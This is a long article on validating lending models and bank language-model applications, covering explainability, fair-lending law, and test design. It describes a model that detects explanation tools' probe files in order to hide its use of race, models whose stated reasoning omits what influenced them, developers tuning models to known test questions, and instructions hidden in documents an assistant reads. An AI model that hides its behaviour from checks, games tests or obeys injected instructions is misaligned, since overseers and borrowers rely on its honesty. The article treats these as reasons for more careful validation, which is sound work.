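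A company can't withhold some of this information just because it considers that information a trade secret. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's in each case. The right belongs to the applicant, so a bank's validator can't use it to inspect a model. But the car lender can ask its vendor for a copy of any explanation the vendor has written for European applicants.

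### A refusal worked through

Suppose the car lender refuses applicants who score below 660 at its branches, and someone scores 640. The score adds up points for five factors. Only the vendor can see this table:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people just above 660 | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payments | 150 | 178 | 172 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 110 | 132 | 150 |
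| Length of credit history | 140 | 128 | 145 |
| Recent applications for credit | 120 | 114 | 118 |
| Mix of loans and cards | 120 | 110 | 115 |
| Total | 640 | 662 | 700 |

The CFPB accepts two methods of choosing the reasons for a denial, and any other method that gives similar results. In one, the vendor compares the applicant with people who only just passed. If the applicant scores 28 points lower than they do on missed payments, 22 points lower on card balances, and higher on everything else, the notice would give those two reasons in that order.

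The vendor can also compare the applicant with all applicants. Card balances then come first, at 40 points behind, followed by missed payments at 22 and length of credit history at 5. This changes the main reason given for the same refusal and may add a third reason. Both notices are lawful, but the applicant might pay down a card after reading this one and focus on paying bills on time after reading the other. The validator should ask the vendor which method it uses. A vendor that doesn't know the lender's cut-off can't compare applicants with those who just passed it.

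### Checking the reason codes

If the lender also buys the credit reports, it can start by comparing them with the reason codes given for refusals. A code for missed payments is wrong if the report shows none. One employee could check a few hundred refusals this way in a week without the vendor's help.

The more revealing test is to change the factor the code names and see whether the score moves. The vendor has to score the altered files, as in the sensitivity tests. Suppose the validator takes 200 invented files that score below 660 and improves the first factor named for each to a level typical of someone who just passes. The scores rise by 27 points on average, compared with 4 when the validator improves a factor the codes didn't name. That is a good result overall, but in 12 files the score doesn't move. If the lender refuses 5,000 people a year and the pattern holds, about 300 of them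 would receive a wrong main reason.

The validator should also improve the applicant's value for each factor that the codes leave out. Under the official interpretation, a lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason, even if its link to repayment is unclear. A vendor that never reported an awkward factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, could pass the first test because every factor it named mattered.

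### Surrogate models and attribution methods

A points table makes the reasons for a decision easy to calculate. A model built from thousands of decision trees has no such table, so vendors estimate the reasons afterward.

A vendor can explain a complex model's decisions by building a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. The vendor scores many files with the complex model, fits a short formula to the results, and reads the reasons from the formula. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the complex model on 95% of 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of which are refusals. If all 500 disagreements are among the refusals, the surrogate is wrong about half the people who will receive a notice. The validator should therefore ask how well the surrogate matches the model on refused applicants. The well-known tool LIME fits a separate surrogate around each applicant, using slightly altered copies of that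 person's file.

Attribution methods instead divide the difference between two scores among the inputs. The most common, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory. In the earlier sensitivity test, a recent late payment lowered an invented file's score from 720 to 655, higher card balances lowered it to 670, and both together lowered it to 560. The late payment cost 65 points when it came first and 110 when the balances were already high, so SHAP gives it the average:

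- Late payment: (65 + 110) / 2 = 87.5 points
- Card balances: (50 + 95) / 2 = 72.5 points

These add up to the full 160 points. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation could require about a million altered versions of each file, so software often approximates the result. The result also depends on the file chosen for comparison, just as the reasons in the earlier refusal example depended on which average the vendor used.

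Either kind of explanation can be plausible but wrong. If a model relies on postcodes but the surrogate uses only incomes, the surrogate may give low income as the reason because income and postcode are correlated. The altered files can describe people who couldn't exist, such as someone with a three-year credit history and a ten-year-old card, and the model may behave differently on such files than on real applicants.

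*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) exploited this second weakness with a model that used race to make decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial files that these tools generate. The tools then often reported the harmless factor as the main one. A vendor would have to do this deliberately, but the experiment shows why a bank shouldn't accept a vendor's explanations as proof that the vendor's model ignores race. The CFPB's first circular had noted that these explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for some models.

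FinRegLab, a research organisation in Washington, tested such tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They used credit bureau data to build underwriting models, from simple logistic regressions to neural networks and boosted decision trees. Seven companies and several open-source tools then explained the models' decisions. The researchers changed the inputs each tool had named and measured how much the predicted risk of default changed.

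Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered, even in the complex models, but none was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used the tools. These findings are encouraging for a vendor that picks its tool carefully and tests it, but a bank whose vendor says only that it "uses SHAP" still needs the test results for that vendor's model.

### Whether unequal outcomes are still illegal

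ECOA prohibits treating applicants differently because of race. For almost 50 years, Regulation B also recognised liability for disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others and either lacks a good enough business reason or could be replaced by a less harmful rule that serves the business as well. In April 2026 the CFPB removed this "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not recognise such liability, a change that took effect on 21 July (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

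A neutral factor can be illegal if it stands in for a protected characteristic. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new wording, which covers proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A bank that bought a secret score doesn't know why the vendor chose its inputs. It should ask and record the answer, because if it learned that an input worked mainly as a proxy for race and kept using it, it would find it harder to deny intent.

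The bureau's interpretation of ECOA may not last. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that two fair-lending groups sued in Washington on 27 May, together with BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that test lending models for discrimination and so have a business interest in the outcome. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October by the National Urban League and an association of community developers. Greenberg Traurig point out that courts need not defer to the bureau's interpretation. But ECOA protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, which may limit federal claims over decisions made in the meantime.

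State law is the more immediate risk for a car lender. On the day the bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. New Jersey has adopted its own rule, and lenders object that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). They mean that a lender can avoid unequal results only by looking at results by race and adjusting for them. Supporters can reply that even if a lender looks at race when comparing two models, the model it picks scores everyone by the same formula. The courts have not settled this, so a lender should take legal advice before choosing a model because of its effect on one group.

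### Testing for discrimination from outputs

The lender can measure unequal outcomes without knowing anything about the formula. Suppose 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 Black applicants apply, and the lender approves 4,800 and 900 of them:

- Approval rate for white applicants: 4,800 / 8,000 = 60%
- Approval rate for Black applicants: 900 / 2,000 = 45%
- Adverse impact ratio: 45% / 60% = 0.75

A rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to investigate. A ratio that low doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income, debts or payment history.

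Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking car loan applicants about race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. Someone with a 70% estimated chance of being Black adds 0.7 to the count of Black applicants. These estimates are reasonable for large groups but too unreliable for judging how the lender treated one person.

The next step is to check whether the same score corresponds to the same default rate in each group. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black borrowers scored between 660 and 679, and 50 of the white borrowers defaulted but only 30 of the Black borrowers. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The score would overstate the risk of Black borrowers in this band, and the lender would probably be rejecting creditworthy Black applicants just below it, although it couldn't confirm this without repayment data for the people it rejected. The lender would have a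 commercial reason to fix the score regardless of the outcome of any lawsuit.

The lender could also look for a fairer score. If another score had a KS of 43.6 instead of 44.3 and an impact ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.75, the lender would have to decide whether the 0.7-point drop in KS matters, since a difference that small could be due to chance alone.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an online lender, disagreed with its own monitor over a similar question. Its model uses information about education as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran the one-change test from outside the company, using only quotes that any customer could obtain. It requested quotes for hypothetical borrowers who were identical except for where they had studied. On a $30,000 five-year loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution,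 would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm analysed Upstart's application data, using estimates of applicants' race, and published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It also searched for alternative models and found one that reduced the gap with slightly lower measured accuracy.

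Upstart declined to adopt the alternative because it considered the lost accuracy important to its business. The monitor thought the company should account for the uncertainty in its accuracy measure, since a difference within the margin of error might not be a real loss. They had not resolved this when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

The monitor's approach makes better statistical sense, provided the test is large enough. With only 40 defaults, a lender could call almost any two models equally accurate and might swap a good model for a much worse one. Upstart's concern is also reasonable, because a tiny loss of accuracy can be expensive over hundreds of thousands of loans. Both sides could have agreed in advance how much accuracy Upstart would give up and how many defaults they needed to measure that loss.

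FinRegLab's results suggest that disparities can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Automated searches for fairer models generally reduced disparities more than the older practice of dropping inputs that correlate with race, at the same accuracy. But only someone who can rebuild the model can run such a search, so a bank that buys scores from a secret model should ask the vendor whether it has run one and what it found.

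### Why a language model's stated reasons are not evidence

Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem of explanation. The model will give fluent reasons for any decision, but they are more output from the same model, not a record of how it reached the decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may do better,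 but a bank can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer.

In lending, a model's explanation could leave out the influence of race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave several language models real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's stated race and credit score. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to use no bias largely removed the gap in approvals. The models tested are out of date, and a bank wouldn't normally state an applicant's race, although a name or address can suggest it.

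If such a model wrote the refusal letter, it might cite the applicant's real debts even if race had also affected the decision. The lender would discover the effect of race only by submitting the same application twice with that one detail changed. A lender that wants a language model to help with notices would be safer calculating the reasons from the credit score and using the language model only to put them into plain words. An employee can then compare each letter with the reason codes.

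## Which validation methods carry over to frontier language models

Most of the methods used to validate the car lender's credit score also work on a frontier language model, but few work without changes. The lender wants such a model to search its lending policy and answer loan officers' questions, such as how long a loan the bank allows on a ten-year-old pickup. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, so the validator who tested the credit score has no federal description of how to test this policy assistant. Michelle Bowman raised the issue as an open question in a May speech (Federal Reserve, 2026): "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?"

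### How a language model differs from a credit score

A credit score is a number that can be checked against later repayment. The assistant replies in text, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before measuring the error rate. If the correct limit is five years, "60 months" and "five years" are equally right, but the assistant might also write three paragraphs that contain the correct limit and an invented exception.

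The lender's staff could also use the same model to summarise complaints and draft letters. Good results in one use are only weak evidence that the model will do well in another. A complaint summary can leave out a minor detail and still be useful, but a policy answer that leaves out an exception is wrong.

The model's reply depends on everything the bank sends with the question, including its standing instructions and the policy passages a search tool has found. A small change to any of these can change the reply.

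Nobody outside the developer has seen the training data. With the credit score, the validator could at least ask whether the development sample included recent immigrants. With a language model, the validator could ask how much of the training data covers used-car lending and how old that material is, but the vendor probably won't answer. *Responsible Innovation* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, describes institutions responding to this lack of visibility by continuously monitoring and repeatedly validating models after launch.

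### How much answers vary between identical requests

A language model can also give different answers to the same request. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured this on three financial tasks: answering questions from large banks' annual filings, writing client messages in a fixed format, and turning plain English into database queries. They ran each of five models 16 times on each task at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words.

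At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word, and two small models produced identical text every time. On the questions about filings, two mid-sized models gave matching answers in 75% and 56% of runs. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, matched in only 12.5%, although with 16 runs the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Consistency also depended on the task. At the higher temperature, the database queries stayed stable, while answers about filings matched in only 25% to 75% of runs.

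Khatchadourian and Franco trace much of the variation to the vendor's servers, citing work by Thinking Machines Lab. The servers process many customers' requests in batches, so the lender's answer may depend on how busy the vendor is. The size of the batch slightly alters the calculation, and if two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer. In the lab's test, a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero.

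The two researchers conclude that the largest model is unfit for regulated work, which goes further than their evidence. Their main measure is how often a model repeats its answer word for word, so "60 months" and "five years" count as a mismatch, while a model that wrongly answered "84 months" every time would score 100%. They also checked whether the figures and cited sources changed, which is closer to what a bank needs. But they allowed figures to differ by 5%, so 62 months would match 60, which the lender can't accept. Both researchers work for IBM, whose Granite model was one of the two with perfect scores, and they tested no closed frontier model.

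Variation makes a single test misleading. Suppose the assistant answers a certain question correctly nine times in ten. A validator who asks the question once will probably see a correct answer and move on, but officers who ask it 200 times a year will get about 20 wrong answers.

### Validating the application

The answer depends on much more than the model, so the bank should validate the whole application: the model, instructions, documents, tools and the person who reviews the output. In its slides, the consultancy iason (2026) makes the same point about prompts, search indexes and the software that connects the steps, all of which materially affect what the system does.

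Suppose the lender cuts its longest loan term for old vehicles from 72 months to 60 but leaves the previous policy in the folder the assistant searches. If the assistant quotes the old policy accurately and the officer offers the wrong loan as a result, no test of the model alone would reveal the fault.

The officers who review the answers matter as much as the model. If 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong and officers notice half of those, 20 errors reach borrowers. After several months of mostly good answers, the officers may check less often and notice only eight of the 40. Then 32 errors reach borrowers, even though the model hasn't changed.

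A bank that runs two applications on one model therefore needs two validations. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 opinion article in Risk.net, reports a somewhat broader proposal from Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, to formally classify both the underlying system and each application as models. Recording the underlying model is sensible because one change by the vendor can affect every application that uses it. But every test involves a particular use, so most of the evidence will come from the applications.

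### What carries over

| Method | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental evidence | In altered form | The vendor discloses little about the model, but the bank can fully document the parts it builds itself. |
| Conceptual soundness of the model | Not at all | No accepted theory links a language model's design to correct answers about a bank's policy. |
| Conceptual soundness of the application | In altered form | The validator can judge whether the documents, tools and review suit the task. |
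| Sensitivity analysis | In altered form | The bank can change any part of its input, but must repeat each request to separate the effect from ordinary variation. |
| Benchmarking | In altered form | Another model or a person can answer the same questions, but someone must judge whether differently worded answers agree. |
| Outcomes analysis | In altered form | Few answers lead to a later event like a default, so the bank usually needs experts to say what was right. |
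| Ongoing monitoring | Whole | The bank can track corrections and complaints without seeing inside the model. |
| Limits on use | Whole | The bank decides who may use the application and for what. |

#### Developmental evidence and conceptual soundness

The lender becomes a developer when it writes the assistant's instructions. Suppose the lender's first draft instructed the assistant to be as helpful as possible, and in trials the assistant made up rules for questions the policy didn't cover. In the second draft, the lender instructed it to say when the policy doesn't cover a question and to name the credit manager. If the lender keeps both drafts and the trial results, its validator has better evidence about this part of the application than the credit score vendor supplied about its formula.

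*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) applies the 2011 guidance similarly. It treats prompts as part of the model's specification, so the review of conceptual soundness covers how the bank wrote them as well as the technical settings. Outcomes analysis also checks for unacceptable language, which a credit score can't contain but an answer can, even when it is complete, relevant and factually correct. For example, an officer might paste an accurate but insulting explanation into an email to an applicant.

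A validator cannot establish conceptual soundness for the language model itself. With a credit scorecard, a validator could argue that people who pay credit cards late are likely to pay car loans late, and then check whether the scorecard reflected that. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that score well with people or automated graders. Neither step gives the validator a reason to expect correct answers about pickup trucks. The validator should state this in the validation report instead of filling the section with the vendor's description of its technology.

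The validator can still criticize the application's design in the usual way. If the policy sets maximum terms in a table by vehicle age, a simple lookup would cost less and be more dependable than a language model. The validator might recommend using the lookup for that question and keeping the assistant for questions that require reading several passages together.

#### Sensitivity analysis and benchmarking

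In a sensitivity analysis of the assistant, changing the vehicle's age from nine years to eleven should change the answer if the policy has a limit at ten, but adding a spelling mistake should not. Suppose the assistant answers the original question correctly in 18 of 20 runs. If it answers the misspelled version correctly in 17 of 20, the difference is probably chance, but if it does so in only nine, the assistant has a real weakness.

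Benchmarking remains common. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, lists it among current practices at leading institutions in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics. These institutions run a second model in parallel and compare the responses. Agreement is weak evidence, though, because leading models were trained on much of the same public text. Both responses could contain the same error, such as counting a lender's 30 days to notify an applicant from the date of application instead of the date the application is complete. For questions about the lender's own rules, an experienced credit manager is a better benchmark than a second model.

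#### Outcomes analysis

In some uses, the bank can still check a language model's predictions against real outcomes. If the model predicts which customer complaints will end in a refund, the bank can count three months later how often it was right, just as it would for a fraud model.

Experts can write down the correct answers for the policy assistant before the test because the policy already contains them. The test then measures agreement with the experts, who can be wrong, as investigators can be about money-laundering alerts. Draft letters are even harder to test because many different letters would be acceptable. Reviewers can check whether each draft states the correct amount, date and reason, but they will sometimes disagree about tone or clarity. The validator should therefore make weaker claims about results on letters than about results on policy limits.

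#### Monitoring and limits on use

The lender can monitor the assistant much as it monitored overrides of the credit score. If officers corrected 3% of answers in March and 8% in April, the validator can start by checking whether the documents or the questions have changed.

Limits on use need more enforcement for an AI assistant than for a credit score, because an officer can type anything into an assistant, including a request to summarise a complaint. A written rule against discussing individual borrowers is useful, but the lender gets more protection by giving the assistant no access to borrowers' records.

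Sharma suggests a stricter limit, a library of prompts that the bank has approved and validated. An officer would choose a standard question about loan terms and fill in the vehicle's age. That makes the application much easier to test, but the officers lose most of the freedom that made a language model attractive.

### Why a vendor's standing is not enough

Results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, are a good argument for a small bank to run its own tests even if it buys the most admired model. The firm's AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of factual questions from many fields, which the model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined.

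In autumn 2026, guessing rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate, 59%, although it came second in both Artificial Analysis' overall ranking and factual accuracy, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate among the leading models, 4%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its general index on 27 October, Argon scored 50, while Opus 5.5 led with 58.

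A more knowledgeable model can give more wrong answers than a less knowledgeable one. Suppose one model answers 66 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest, giving 17 wrong answers. Another answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrong on 4% of the rest, giving two wrong answers and declining 48 times. A marketing team looking for ideas might prefer the first, but the car lender would probably prefer the second, because an officer who gets no answer can phone the credit manager, while one who gets a wrong answer may promise a borrower a loan the bank doesn't offer.

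These rates don't predict how often the lender's assistant will be wrong. The benchmark tests a model's recall, whereas the assistant is given the policy text, and the models might rank differently on that task. A low rate also isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions in October, so a bank shouldn't compare the new figures with older ones. The firm recommends choosing a model by the demands of the use case instead of its general performance.

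### Whether testing from outside is enough

The lender tests the model only from outside, and Casper and colleagues argue that this kind of access cannot support a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction and must guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets tend to miss rare failures, such as those caused by a phrase that defeats the safeguards or a hidden trigger planted during training. Testers also can't examine the vendor's filters separately from the model, so they may not know whether the model or a filter stopped a bad answer. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

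Auditors with access to the weights can also use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, and fine-tune it to see whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Documents about the training data help them decide where to look for problems.

This argument is convincing for audits of a whole model, which could be used for anything. Validating one narrow use requires less scrutiny. The lender needs to measure how often the assistant misstates a 60-page policy to 40 officers who can open the policy themselves, and it doesn't need to test whether the model could help someone write a computer virus. Casper and colleagues leave room for this distinction, because they call for more access when an audit needs more scrutiny.

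Some of their objections are also weaker here. The lender owns the instructions, the documents and the search tool, so it can test those parts separately. The vendor is unlikely to have tuned the model to questions the lender wrote last week about an unpublished policy. Rare failures remain a problem, but an officer who checks the policy before making an offer can catch many of them.

The reply holds only while the use stays narrow. If the lender puts the assistant on its public website, anyone can type anything into it, and some people will try to trick it into promising a loan. Even if the assistant answered 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, its error rate could still be about 1%, or 500 wrong answers in 50,000 conversations a year. If it reads outsiders' documents, attackers could also hide instructions in them, as Hsu describes. A dishonest car dealer could do this in a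 sales contract. An assistant that reads only the bank's own policy is far less exposed.

### Three approaches to governing language models

#### Extending model risk practice

The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* favours adapting the existing frameworks for models and outside suppliers. It argues that they already cover the right basic questions: how a model works, how the bank tests and monitors it, who is accountable, and how the bank oversees its suppliers. Harker similarly argues for using the tools that examiners already have. Starting with the existing frameworks is also practical, because a bank's validators are already independent and may have the authority to delay a launch.

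Large banks have shown that they can validate third-party generative AI. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative AI by default, including assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, before the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* Sharma based the proposal to classify these systems as models on real tests but kept the results confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much validation improved the systems.

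The main argument against this approach comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and in October 2025 called the 2011 guidance "not the appropriate framework under which to evaluate non-deterministic AI models". PYMNTS reports that the institute wanted regulators to narrow the guidance, which it said was designed for deterministic models used in capital and liquidity calculations. In a July letter, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) went further and called traditional validation ineffective for models that can give different outputs for the same input.

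Validators often check a traditional model by rebuilding it, entering the same data and expecting the same number. This works less well for a language model, because its answers can vary randomly and a mismatch may not signal a mistake. But banks already price complicated securities with simulations that use random numbers, and validators check whether the results fall within an acceptable range. They can likewise measure how often an assistant is wrong without predicting its next answer, although the lack of a single right answer is a harder problem than randomness.

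The letter's alternative is also closer to validation than its wording suggests. The two groups describe banks measuring AI performance against the objectives of each use, risk thresholds and business outcomes, which is much of what outcomes analysis and monitoring do. The main difference may be who does the work. If the sales team that wants an assistant also picks its metrics and judges its results, nobody independent can stop a bad launch. A bank that kept the work independent could stop calling it "validation" without much harm.

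#### Building a separate regime

Hsu asks whether ChatGPT is a model, software or a service. It calculates outputs like a model, carries out tasks like software, and comes from an outside supplier like a service. Banks usually govern models, software and services separately, so a bank that treats an AI system only as a model could overlook what the system can do or how much the bank depends on its supplier. Hsu compares this to the years before 2008, when regulators and investors treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe.

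Banks can fit AI into their existing processes, modify and combine those processes, or write a separate framework for AI. Hsu doesn't recommend the same option for every bank, but he thinks existing frameworks are unsuitable for an agent that researches investments and places trades by itself. He also argues that standard validation techniques don't work on generative AI and that banks need evaluations designed for it.

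A separate regime could cover attacks, actions and errors together, which a validator of credit scores may not know how to do. But a small bank would have to staff another process. The practices Hsu recommends include risk tiers, performance measures and a challenger model, which a model risk team would recognise. Much of the new regime could therefore duplicate existing work unless it replaced some of it.

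#### Treating them as software or staff

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that most banks classed Copilot as a productivity tool and skipped validation. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." That is right if validation means showing that a model works for every possible use, but the bank could still test Copilot for one specific task.

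Some banks manage AI agents like human users of their systems. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers describe giving each agent its own identity, permissions suited to its role, and performance monitoring. This works well for controlling access, because denying an agent access to customer records prevents it from leaking them.

The comparison with employees is less useful for finding out whether an AI assistant's answers are correct. Forty loan officers will each misunderstand different parts of the policy, and colleagues may correct them, but one assistant can give all 40 the same wrong answer on the same morning. A manager can also judge a new employee partly from experience with similar people, but that experience is a poor guide to which questions a language model will get wrong.

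The car lender can combine these approaches according to what each application might do. The OCC's November framework suggests classifying risk in the same way. For a tool that helps staff draft internal emails, access controls and basic training are probably enough. The policy assistant also needs independent tests of its answers, because officers will act on them. An agent that could grant payment holidays would need all of these measures, plus tests in which people try to trick it and a way to stop it quickly.

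## Testing a language model for one use in a bank

Suppose a large bank gets 400,000 money-laundering alerts a year. An investigator opens each one, reads the customer's file and recent payments, and either closes the alert or escalates it for a full investigation. The bank wants a vendor's language model to read the file first and draft a recommendation with reasons, but the investigator would still decide. The car lender could test its policy assistant in much the same way, but it would have fewer past cases.

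### Stating the use

The bank first writes down what the application is for. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes the investigator's task as deciding whether an alert has an innocent explanation, the customer needs continued monitoring, or the alert needs a deeper investigation. This bank wants the model to recommend only closing or escalating an alert, so it instructs the model to recommend escalation whenever the file doesn't clearly support closing.

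The bank also lists the information the model will receive, such as the rule that triggered the alert, the period the alert covers and the payments involved. Investigators may have been relying on information the model won't have, such as what a branch manager told them by phone.

The bank then forbids some uses:

- closing an alert without an investigator's decision
- handling possible matches to a sanctions list
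- writing the suspicious activity report that goes to FinCEN
- answering questions about customers who have no part in the alert

Software can enforce most of this, for instance by giving the application no permission to change an alert's status.

### Ranking failures by severity

A single error rate would mean little because it would count a misspelled street name the same as a missed drug trafficker. The bank sorts possible failures by severity and sets a limit for each before the test. The top of the 95% range for each error rate has to fall below its limit.

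| Severity | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | The draft recommends closing the alert despite clear evidence of a crime in the file | 0.05% of drafts |
| Material | The draft gives the wrong total for cash deposits or leaves out a payment the investigator needs to know about | 4% of drafts |
| Minor | The draft misspells a street name | None, but the bank counts them |

No regulator has published a pass mark for this kind of test. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a firm needed 95%, and whether a model should match people or beat them. One firm had noticed that colleagues expected AI to be nearly perfect, even at tasks where people were not. For comparison, the bank can grade its investigators' own write-ups by the same rules. If 3% of those contain a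 material error, a 4% limit for model drafts that someone will check is defensible.

### Choosing the cases

The validator picks 600 alerts at random from the past year. Each file should look as it did when the investigator opened it, without the investigator's notes or the outcome. The people who write the model's instructions shouldn't see these files.

A random sample of alerts will include few unusual ones, so the validator adds 100 rare cases, such as a charity sending money to a war zone or a file in two languages, and 100 hostile cases, described below. The validator keeps the results for these 200 separate, because if they were mixed with the 600 random alerts, the error rate would no longer be an estimate for a normal year.

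The 600 alerts should also come from as many customers as possible. Ten alerts on one customer involve much the same payments and documents, so a model that misreads one will often misread the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 600 alerts came from 60 customers with ten each, and the correlation was 0.2, they would provide as much information as 600 / 2.8, or about 214, independent cases.

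*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections for grouped cases give ranges that are too narrow when there are few groups, and that language model tests often draw on just two to ten sources. It uses the variation between sources in earlier tests to plan new ones. A bank could do the same when testing its second or third application.

### Labelling the cases and measuring agreement

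Two experienced investigators label every case "close" or "escalate" and list the facts a good draft should contain. Neither sees the model's draft or the other's label. Each investigator spends half an hour per case, so the labeling takes 600 hours, far more than any other part of the test.

Suppose both escalate 60 alerts, both close 480, and they disagree on the other 60, with each escalating 30 that the other would close. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. But each of them closes 85% of alerts, so they would agree often even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

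- Agreement expected by chance: 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%
- Kappa: (90% − 74.5%) / (100% − 74.5%) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At least one of the two investigators wanted to escalate each of 120 alerts, but they agreed on only 60. The bank's escalation rules may be vague, in which case it should rewrite them before it tests anything. A senior investigator can settle the 60 disputed cases, but the validator should keep them marked as disputed, because a model output that differs from the final label on one of them still matches the judgment of an experienced investigator. A recommendation to close an alert that both investigators wanted to escalate is a fault in the model.

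### Running the application and grading the drafts

The validator runs all 600 files through the whole application, using the data feeds, instructions and model version that the bank plans to launch, and records each step. Suppose a draft leaves out a $40,000 wire transfer. If the transfer was in the text sent to the model, the model missed it. Otherwise, the data feed dropped it, and a better model would not help. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which reports on a large test exercise in Singapore, similarly recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs.

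Graders compare the facts in each draft with the experts' list. Precision is the share of the draft's facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the listed facts that appear in the draft. If the list has ten facts and the draft contains eight of them plus an invented one, its precision is 8/9, or 89%, and its recall is 80%. Neither number shows whether the draft omitted the customer's middle name or a $40,000 wire transfer, so the graders also have to rate severity.

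### What 600 cases can show

Suppose 12 of the 600 drafts have a material error and none has a severe one. The material error rate is 2.0%, with a 95% range of about 1.2% to 3.5%. The top of that range is below the bank's 4% limit. At 400,000 alerts a year, a 2.0% rate means 8,000 drafts with a material error, with a range of roughly 5,000 to 14,000.

The test found no severe errors in 600 cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or 2,000 severe errors a year. The bank's limit is 0.05%, or 200 a year, and it would need about 6,000 cases without a severe error to show that the model meets it.

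A common way to calculate these ranges, taking the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable here. It gives 0.9% to 3.1% for the material errors and exactly 0% to 0% for the severe ones, which would mean that the bank had proved severe errors impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The method is also inaccurate in larger tests if errors are rare. The Wilson method, which produced the 1.2% to 3.5% range, is available in most statistical software.

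### What repeated runs add

The model can produce different drafts from the same file, so the bank might run each of its 600 cases five times, giving 3,000 drafts. If 60 had a material error, the rate would still be 2%, but treating the drafts as 3,000 separate cases would give a range of 1.6% to 2.6%. If there were no severe errors, it would also give a severe error rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 400 severe errors a year instead of fewer than 2,000.

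Both figures are too optimistic, because the five drafts concern the same customer and the same payments. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between cases from variation between runs. For N cases with R runs each:

Variance of the score = (variation between cases + variation between runs / R) / N

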